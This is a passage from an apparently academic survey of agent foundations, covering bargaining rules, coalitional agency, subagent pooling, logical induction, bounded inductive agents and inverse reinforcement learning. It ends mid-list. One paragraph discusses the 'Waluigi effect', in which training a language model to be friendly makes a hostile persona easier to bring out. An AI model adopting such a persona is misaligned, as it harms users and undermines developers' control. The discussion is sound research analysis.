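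The rule also does not require comparing one member's utility with another's. Garrabrant shows that we can always rescale the members' utilities so that each gets 1 from the Nash outcome. On that scale, the Nash outcome maximizes both the total utility, as a utilitarian wants, and the utility of the worst-off member, as an egalitarian wants.

But geometric averages conflict with independence. If only one of two people can have an indivisible prize, giving it to either scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin scores ½ × ½ = ¼. *Unpacking geometric rationality* explains that the rule can favour a random choice because it multiplies the members' utilities.

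Garrabrant defends this with the example of a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job offer in California, which would be wonderful for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. These utilities fit the story, with zero for failing to agree:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
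| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California is not an option, they choose Boston. Suppose there is an 80% chance of the job offer, and they must decide in advance where to go if it does not come. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 and 8.8, and the product is 17.6. With Atlanta, they are 2.2 and 8.2, and the product is 18.04. The couple therefore prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers an 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback to the same chance with Boston as the fallback. This violates independence. Garrabrant thinks the pattern is reasonable, because Bob does so well in most cases that he can give way in the rest.

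Someone might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the job offer fails to arrive, then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. They would refuse because they are sticking to their agreement. Like an agent following the Caprice rule, they avoid losses by letting their choice depend on something that is no longer possible. Gustafsson's decision-tree separability rules out such choices, so the dispute over independence depends on the same principle as the one over completeness.

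### The defence of independence

One defence is that the couple satisfies independence once it has made its agreement. Their plan maximises Alice's utility divided by 2.2 plus Bob's utility divided by 8.2. Atlanta scores 1.49 and Boston scores 1.40, so an expected-utility maximiser with these weights would also move to Atlanta. If California had never been an option, bargaining would have produced different weights, and Boston would have scored higher. An agent can therefore satisfy independence even though the method used to choose its weights violates it.

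A commenter on Ngo's proposal made a similar argument about two AI systems that merge. The systems would want a Pareto efficient result, and if they share beliefs, an expected-utility maximiser with suitable weights on their utilities can provide it. They may have to toss a coin to choose the weights. Suppose one system cares only about turning at least 60% of the available matter into paperclips, and the other wants the same for staples. A merged agent that maximised a weighted sum would pursue whichever goal scored higher under its weights, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree if a trusted coin toss decided which goal the merged agent would have.

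This defence is strong when the members can bargain over a complete plan, but weaker if they keep meeting situations they did not foresee, since they must then either keep weights that now look unfair or bargain again.

Another defence is to describe the outcomes more finely. Moving to Atlanta after Bob missed a good chance of a job in California is arguably different from moving there when he never had one. A utility function that treats these as different outcomes can fit the couple's choices without violating independence. But Shah used the same method to fit a utility function to a twitching robot, so finer descriptions make the axiom easier to satisfy by making it less informative.

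Other critics said that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for easy compensation. Critics also told him that he had described a procedure for making group decisions, which might be fair or practical without being anyone's preference. He asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not. If a person is also a coalition of subagents, the distinction between preferences and group procedures is hard to maintain.

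### Threats and the ROSE value

Nash's rule favours a player who can make disagreement worse for the other side. Economists have generalised it to games in which players can threaten one another. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that these generalisations rest on imaginary contests between two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A player who acquires a more destructive weapon therefore gets a better deal.

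Suppose Alice has $100, and Bob can do something that would earn him $10 and destroy her money. One bargaining rule, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, starts from the outcome where Bob does this, which leaves Alice with nothing and Bob with $10. If he doesn't do it, they have $90 more in total. The rule splits that $90 equally, so Alice ends up with $45 and Bob with $55.

A researcher who writes as Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the version for two players who can pay each other, one player goes first and chooses the action that maximizes the difference between the most the two could then earn together and the most the other could then earn alone. The first player receives this difference, and the second receives the rest of the largest total the two could earn. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff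 over both orders.

If Alice has the initiative in the example, she gets $100 − $10 = $90. If Bob has it, he gets $10 by preparing to destroy her money, and Alice again gets $90. She therefore pays him only what he gives up by leaving her money alone. If destroying it earned him nothing, she would pay him nothing, whereas the CoCo value would still give him $50.

Diffractor proved that giving players buttons that destroy other people's utility without reducing their own never changes the ROSE value. He also proved that, when Alice can do nothing but pay Bob, it is the only rule with several desirable properties. Whether this holds for two players in general is an open question. The rule does not stop every threat, because a threat that depends on the other player's behaviour can be hard to distinguish from an offer of help.

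Resistance to threats also has a drawback. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that Alice wants, and he has no other use for it. Throwing it away would gain him nothing, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him only for the trivial effort of handing it over. To recover the cost of his ingredients, he would have to make a deal with her before baking.

### Coalitional agency

In 2025 Ngo proposed that the members of a coalition should bargain over procedures for making decisions. Bargaining over outcomes would require them to foresee every situation, and agreeing to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities would require them to learn what those utilities are. The obvious way to learn them is to ask, but members can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20, and a robot divides the cake to maximise the sum of the utilities they report. If Alice triples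 her figures and Bob reports honestly, giving her the whole cake scores 90 and halving it scores 80, so she gets it all.

Ngo therefore wants procedures that are incentive-compatible. In his simplest example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice can guarantee herself half of the cake's value to her by cutting it into two pieces that she likes equally. This protects honest people, but it does not fully remove the incentive to be strategic. If half the cake is chocolate, half is vanilla, and Alice knows that Bob cares only about chocolate, she can offer him a piece with slightly more than half the chocolate and keep almost three-quarters of the cake.

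In Ngo's design, a prediction market sets the agent's beliefs. Subagents trade shares in claims about what will happen, so each can specialise and profit from correcting the others. An auction chooses the agent's actions, because a complex plan usually needs one subagent to control all its steps. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, and a sensible subagent bids no more than it expects to receive. Subagents must vote on values, because no later observation can reveal which of them had the right values.

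Ngo favours random-ballot voting, in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote. Suppose Alice and Bob have one vote each. Each has a favourite option worth 1 to them and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. If they vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, so both would gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. But if Bob votes for the compromise, Alice can vote for her favourite and expect 0.85. Without a way to enforce the deal, they face the same prisoner's dilemma that made the committee's contracts fragile. Another weakness Ngo notes is that bargaining encourages voters to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

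There are theorems about some of these parts, including those from work on logical induction and bounded inductive agents, but none about the whole design. Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over decision procedures would in many cases arrive at something like this design, though he describes his work as vague and tentative. Even if each procedure is incentive-compatible by itself, the combination might not be. For example, a subagent could accept a small loss in the prediction market to move a price that helps its preferred plan win the auction.

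Ngo cites Critch's result as evidence that markets are a natural outcome of bargaining, since the members gain influence by predicting well, as traders gain money. The result gives only limited support to the market part of Ngo's design, because Critch assumes that the members already know one another's beliefs. His theorem therefore does not show that they would report their beliefs honestly.

Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, disputes the idea that agents in general are coalitions. If every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends. Chess engines are agents but have no subagents in any useful sense, and the same is true of a practical approximation of AIXI that learned several simple games from scratch. Wyeth expects that strong pressure to perform well will turn subagents into mere components. He compares the result to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms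 so tightly integrated that people mistake it for a single jellyfish.

Ngo replied that the division ends with subagents whose tasks are very simple, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He expects coalitions to be useful for harder tasks, where different parts of an agent understand the world in incompatible ways. One part may devise a clever plan that another cannot analyse but has good reason to distrust. He thinks coalitional and AIXI-like agents would behave alike if they were good enough at planning, but that the level required is well beyond what he would call superintelligence. He also agreed that the theory needs much more mathematics. Wyeth later became less confident that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but remained unconvinced by coalitional agency.

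### Goals as probability distributions

Ngo's other starting point was active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a kind of prediction. As Levine presents it, the agent has a goal distribution g that assigns high probability to the observations it wants. A creature whose goal distribution favours a body temperature of 37°C finds the cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent chooses a policy to minimise its expected free energy,

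Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

where xₜ is its observation at time t, zₜ is the hidden state of the world, and I(zₜ; xₜ) measures how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about that state.

Without the information term, this is the same as maximising expected utility when the utility of an observation is log g(x). The information term makes the agent value learning for its own sake, while an expected-utility maximiser usually values information only if it might lead to better choices. The theory also needs a goal distribution separate from the agent's predictions. Otherwise the agent could minimise surprise by staying in a dark, quiet room. Ngo objects that active inference doesn't explain how goals inside one agent compete and bargain.

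Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, supply part of the missing mathematics. They model each agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes. The agent acts by drawing an outcome at random from Pᵢ, and its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). They chose this utility because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. A group combines its members' distributions by logarithmic pooling:

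P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where the weights βᵢ add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities do the same. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities and converting it back into probabilities. The group therefore uses Harsanyi's formula, but it samples an outcome where Harsanyi's group would pick the best one.

A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing dinner:

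| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Bob | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 93.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Pooling raises each member's expected utility from −0.380 to −0.338 because it makes their shared favourite outcome more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist whenever there are at least three possible outcomes.

With only two outcomes, Alice and Bob cannot both gain. If member i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, that member's gain is

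(x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

The pooled probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If Alice assigns pizza a probability of 0.9 and Bob assigns it 0.6, an equally weighted pool assigns it about 0.79. Pizza is the favourite of both, so Bob gains from the change and Alice loses. If they have different favourites, both lose, because the pool makes each member's favourite less likely.

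Linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities directly, also fails for any number of outcomes. It is equivalent to choosing a member at random and letting that member decide. In the dinner example, it gives curry and sushi 5.5% each, and both members' expected utility falls to −0.484. In general, a member's gain is the entropy of its own distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus a nonnegative quantity. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and an average of distributions is at least as spread out as its members are on average. The weighted average of the gains therefore cannot be positive.

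Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights lets every agent gain. An agent may gain from joining a group even though one of its own subagents loses, so a bargain that benefits every member of a group may not benefit all of their subagents.

They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be friendly seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. If training strengthens a friendly component while keeping the model's overall distribution almost unchanged, and no other component on its side loses weight, then an opposing component must gain weight. The result depends heavily on the overall distribution barely changing, but developers often train a model because they want its behaviour to change.

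The results on who gains also depend on how the theory defines an agent. Alice could get an expected utility of −0.117 by always choosing pizza, far better than joining the group, but in the model she must choose at random from her distribution. The model also compares the group with each member having complete control. In most bargaining problems, people have much less control without a deal, so both may gain even when there are only two outcomes.

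If an agent's utility can differ from the logarithm of its own probabilities, two agents can both gain from pooling even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose Alice nearly always picks tea although she wants coffee, and Bob nearly always picks coffee although he wants tea. An equally weighted pool picks each drink half the time, so both get the drink they want more often.

The theorems also do not identify subagents inside a real system. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in their model can be split into any number of different components, but say these components need not correspond to circuits or personas in a trained network. Subagents in the model cannot misreport their distributions, so the theorems do not show whether a coalition of self-interested subagents would choose logarithmic pooling or the markets, auctions and votes that Ngo proposed.

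## Market prices as beliefs

Ngo's coalitional agent would take its beliefs from a prediction market among its parts. Nine years before Ngo's proposal, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how market prices could serve as a single reasoner's probabilities. The paper replaces the usual requirement that beliefs be perfectly consistent with a weaker one, that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited money by betting against them. It also gives an algorithm that meets this requirement, but the algorithm is far too slow to use and does not choose actions. Later work on bounded inductive agents applies similar ideas to decisions.

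### Logical uncertainty

Someone is logically uncertain if they know exactly which machine is in Soares and Fallenstein's box but have not worked out where the ball will land. Alice is also logically uncertain if she has not had time to calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. She can settle that question by calculating, whereas she would have to observe something new to learn the result of a coin toss.

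Standard probability theory rules this out because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, as it implies every other truth of arithmetic. Alice must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. One response is to enforce the rule only after someone proves the implication, but this does not tell Alice what to believe before the proof.

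The Dutch book argument sets too high a standard for the same reason. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell Alice a bet that is certain to lose, even if she could not have done the calculation in time. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells called for a weaker version of the argument, with a standard that real reasoners could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

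### A trade against inconsistent prices

In a market for sentences, a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. If a share in φ costs 50 cents and a share in "not φ" costs 40 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents. If the prices added up to $1.10, the trader could make the same profit by selling one of each.

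The trader doesn't need to predict whether φ is true, or even interpret φ. Most methods for combining expert advice require each expert to make predictions, but here a trader can contribute a single logical fact, such as that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. The prices combine the contributions of many such traders.

If the trader makes 10 cents once, the reasoner has made only a small mistake. But if the two prices still add up to 90 cents every day after that, the trader can repeat the purchase and gain without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out only this unlimited gain, so a reasoner may make mistakes as long as it eventually stops making those that a reasonably fast program could keep exploiting.

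### The logical induction criterion

The formal version has four ingredients:

- A deductive process slowly produces theorems. By day n, it has produced a finite set Dₙ.
- A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day.
- A trader is a program that produces a trading rule each day, specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
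- A plausible world on day n is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true.

Let Tᵢ be the trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of its total holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n}

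has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it, and is then called a logical inductor. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put this less formally: no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits.

For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. If the deductive process takes 100 days to produce this theorem, the trader may appear to have lost about $50 by then, because its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. After that, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

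Trading rules must also be continuous, which means that a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order. Without this requirement, there might be no price that balances the market. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would trade at every price, so the market could never balance. A continuous trader has to reduce its order gradually to zero before switching from buying to selling, so there is a price at which it does neither.

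### Building the market

The algorithm sets each day's prices in four steps:

1. It lists the traders by going through every pair of a computer program and a time limit, and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. The kth trader joins on day k.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than remains of its budget in some plausible world.
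3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, multiplying the orders of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The most that this large trader can lose is Σ b × 2^(−k−b), summed over all k and b, which equals $2.
4. It finds prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, in any world.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which economists also use to prove that market-clearing prices exist. Let p be the price of a sentence and T(p) the number of shares the large trader would buy, with a negative number for sales. Now adjust every price at once by the rule

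new price = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))),

where T may also depend on the other prices. This raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1. Because the trading rules are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for the full $1 or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make money. The algorithm searches for rational numbers close enough to these prices, which is why it allows a gain of 2^(−n).

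Suppose Alice buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p, Bob buys 0.4 − p, and Alice's orders have twice the weight. Together they order 2(0.8 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 2 − 3p shares. This is zero when p is ⅔, so at that price Alice buys what Bob sells. If the sentence turns out to be false, Alice loses money and may have to trade less in future.

The large trader's gains over all time add up to less than $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and that copy's profits would eventually exceed the $2 that all the others can lose. The large trader would then gain without limit, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

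The market has the advantage because it sets prices after inspecting the traders' rules. Svozil (2026) illustrates how much this order matters in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*. For any trading program that always returns an exact position, he constructs a computable series of prices that falls whenever the program holds the asset and rises whenever it has sold the asset short. A program that holds one share, then shorts one share and then stops might face prices of 100, 90 and 99, and lose 19. But if the trader can run the program that generates the prices, and the price changes at every step, it can profit each time. A logical inductor is safe only from traders with less computing time than it has. A trader with enough time to calculate distant digits of π could exploit it.

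### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the properties of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one, so the price of every sentence must converge. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0.

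Simpler methods can also get this right in the limit, such as giving every sentence a probability of zero and raising it to one when a proof is found. Logical inductors have the advantage that they can recognise patterns long before finding the proofs. Take a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let φₙ say that it does so on input n. Proving φₙ may require running the program for a very long time. But a fast program can write down the sentences, and all of them are theorems, so the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. The combined price of the three possible outputs also approaches $1, even when no trader can tell which output is correct.

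If there is no pattern to find, the prices settle on frequencies. For example, if no polynomial-time method can predict the relevant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense: among sentences with prices near 80 cents, about 80% are true, as long as that percentage converges. It may never converge. Suppose the sentences come in ever larger blocks, and every sentence in a block is true if one hard-to-compute digit is even. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, the the share of true sentences so far may be far above 50%.

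The theory also covers sentences about the market's own prices. If φₙ is the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no trader on the list can reliably tell whether it is above or below 80 cents.

This was important to agent foundations because an agent that plans ahead has to rely on conclusions it will reach later. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Logical inductors manage a weaker kind of self-trust, which is roughly

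E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

In words, the probability of φ, given that its later price will be above 95 cents, is at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold because a sharp one would give the wrong result for paradoxical sentences. For example, if φ says that its own later price will be below 50 cents, a later price of 50 cents or more makes φ certainly false.

A logical inductor based on the standard axioms of arithmetic comes to expect that no proof of a contradiction exists below any length it can compute. But its probability that the axioms are consistent never reaches 1, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency. This probability is a market price, and it can't sink to zero either. If it did, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total while accumulating ever more shares that might each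 be worth $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that others had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner, and their algorithm has 12 of them. No algorithm could have all 17. For instance, no computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can also become certain of every true generalisation as it sees more instances.

### Running time and missing deadlines

Nearly all these theorems describe long-run behavior. The market would still satisfy the criterion if every price were set to zero on day 23, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

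There is also no program that can calculate, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. If there were, we could search for a proof of φ while checking whether its price missed any of these deadlines. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1 and eventually misses a deadline. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is provable, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can do for arithmetic.

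The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, on which AIXI is based. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but it influenced practical ones. If some sentences stand for observations instead of mathematical claims, the algorithm's limiting prices give any finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it.

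The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a given task will require. Both gaps matter for safety because an overseer would like to know what a system with a certain amount of computing power cannot work out. Logical induction offers a standard for good reasoning in the long run, but nobody can use it to check whether a particular system reasons well today.

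### From prices to choices

A logical inductor cannot concentrate its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. Even if someone wants to know about only one conjecture, the algorithm still processes every trader and every sentence they trade on. Prices also do not fully solve the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills. To evaluate taking the five, an agent that nearly always takes the ten would have to divide one tiny price by another. If the price of "I take the five" is a tenth of a cent, an error of a tenth of a cent in the price of "I take the five and get five dollars" can change the estimated probability of getting five dollars from 1 to 0.

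*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead. Its agent faces a series of problems, each with finitely many options. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory does not assume that there is a fact about this. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit, and each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

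A bounded inductive agent must satisfy two conditions. It must not overestimate in the long run, so if eₜ is its estimate and rₜ its reward in round t, the average

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

over the first T rounds must be at most zero in the limit. It must also have a reason to ignore attractive promises. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. Over those tests, the sum of rₜ − hₜ, where hₜ is the promised reward, must fall towards minus infinity in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

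Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known sum x, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. It never breaks its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, it earns 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis. That is more than the hypothesis promises, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must actually earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do this only if it nearly always bets when x is below 0.5 and takes the known sum when x is above 0.5.

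The criterion also handles a problem that has no consistent answer for an agent that knows all logical facts. A safe option pays ½. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option here, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option such an agent knows it will choose, the other looks better. For a bounded inductive agent, a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises ½ always delivers that payoff. The agent must therefore earn ½ on average, which requires it to take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It has to keep testing a hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1, but each test pays 0, so the tests can become very rare.

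An agent can choose which hypothesis to follow by holding an auction in which each hypothesis is a trader. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes giving each decision to the highest bidder. If the winner pays its bid and keeps the reward, a hypothesis that keeps overbidding will run out of money, though a small occasional allowance would let it be tested again. If the agent also uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward, its total overestimate equals the traders' total loss. The traders can't lose more than they were given, so the average overestimate approaches zero if the allowances are small enough.

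Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computationally bounded agents can satisfy the criterion, and derive three main consequences:

- If some option always guarantees a reward of at least l, the agent learns to earn at least l. In the limit, it therefore avoids Dutch books.
- If some option pays a random or random-looking reward with mean μ, the agent learns to earn at least μ.
- If two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

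The result about games allows mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. But it also allows mutual defection, and does not establish which outcome is more likely. The focus on the current round is a serious restriction, because an agent that ignores how its choices affect later problems cannot make long-term plans.

Prices may help agents cooperate in another way. Levine discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. But a FairBot with a limited proof search defects against an opponent whose cooperation is too hard to prove, just as it does against one that will defect. With a logical inductor, a program could instead assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise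 it as the proof search continued, though it would still need a rule for acting on that probability.

### Markets that learn to act

AI researchers had built agents out of markets long before logical induction. In John Holland's learning classifier systems, if-then rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board, and some of the messages were actions. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the bidders set their own bids and required trading to conserve credit. Eric Baum added strict property rights in his Hayek Machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people.

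In the Hayek Machine, agents trade the right to act and collect the reward. Suppose completing a two-step task earns 10. After the first step, an agent that knows how to do the second bids 9 for its turn. It pays the 9 to the agent that did the first step, completes the task and collects the 10. If the first agent paid 7 for its own turn, it gains 2 even though it never receives a reward directly. Payments pass credit back to the steps that made success possible, and at equilibrium each agent has an incentive to bid the total future reward it expects from the current situation.

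Later researchers gave such systems an external memory so they could handle tasks where the agent sees only part of its situation. Others replaced the ordinary auction with a second-price auction and proved that a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, produces the best possible overall policy. This result is stronger than anything the criterion for bounded inductive agents implies about long-term plans, but it assumes that the market reaches equilibrium.

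Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call these designs "deep markets", because the whole state of the world passes from one agent to the next. They propose "wide markets", in which the state consists of separate goods, such as a quantity of iron ore, and many agents act at once on the goods they own. An agent then needs to value only its own inputs and outputs. A baker who can turn two kilograms of flour into a loaf worth $6 should offer up to $3 a kilogram for flour, whatever else is happening in the economy.

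Once buyers and sellers are matched, repeating this calculation backwards from consumers through each producer gives a price for everything in the market. The calculation is the chain rule, which is also the basis of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a deep market can perform the same computation as a common type of neural network. However, they give money only to agents that already contain the network's weights, so the proof does not show that trading would find those weights.

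One hope is that markets could spend more steps on harder problems and improve any part of a system, since a trader could profit from a change to anything, including the way the system learns. This last claim still needs formal results. Wide markets also bring back problems that economists know well. Computing equilibrium prices for many goods is often intractable, and it is unclear how to divide up property when agents cannot see the full state. Another open question is how to express standard learning tasks as wide markets.

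Holland's and Baum's systems were working programs, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh promised a software library for building new ones. Logical induction is much further from use. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a simplified version in a narrow domain, with only very fast traders and approximate prices found by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. They did not know whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns. Later work has mostly extended the theory.

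## Revealed preference and the inference of goals

Paul Samuelson's method of revealed preference infers what people want from what they buy. Alignment researchers hoped to use it to teach machines about human goals and, more recently, to find out whether machines have goals of their own. Economists have an exact test of whether purchases fit a utility function, and researchers now use versions of it on language models. But nobody can infer a goal from behaviour without assuming something about how competently the agent pursues it. Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour has worked better when its goal is already known.

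### Afriat's theorem

Suppose we observe several purchases. In purchase t, the prices are pₜ and the buyer spends a whole budget on the bundle of goods xₜ. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more, the buyer could have had it, so we say that xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ. This also applies through chains of purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₜ did not cost less than xₛ when the buyer chose xₛ:

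pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ.

Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2 on Monday, and an agent buys five oranges. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and it buys five apples. It spends $10 each day, but five apples would have cost $5 on Monday, and five oranges would have cost $5 on Tuesday. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other with money to spare, which violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

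Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only way to fail. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of goods would lead to all of them. Both are equivalent to the existence of numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that, for every pair of purchases,

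uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar at time t. For the fruit buyer, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −5λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Afriat also proposed an efficiency index that measures how inconsistent a buyer's purchases are. We multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 and count a bundle as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. The fruit buyer's rejected bundles each cost half the budget, so the buyer's index is 0.5. A consistent buyer scores 1, but an inconsistent one can too if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

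Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function does not apply here, because the theorem allows only utility functions over bundles of goods. This restriction makes the test informative, but the test also assumes that tastes stay the same between purchases and that the buyer doesn't care about prices for their own sake. Someone who buys the more expensive fruit to impress guests would fail the test even though they got what they wanted.

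### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes it as roughly the machine-learning counterpart of revealed preference. Its data are a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state of its environment, rather than the purchases Afriat used. The reward function R scores each step, and the agent values the total Σ γᵗRₜ, where the discount rate γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

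A machine that only imitated people would be unlikely to outperform them and might not know what to do in a new environment. If it learned their goals instead, it could pursue those goals in ways they had not thought of.

To get from behaviour to goals, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. Most use one of three:

- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
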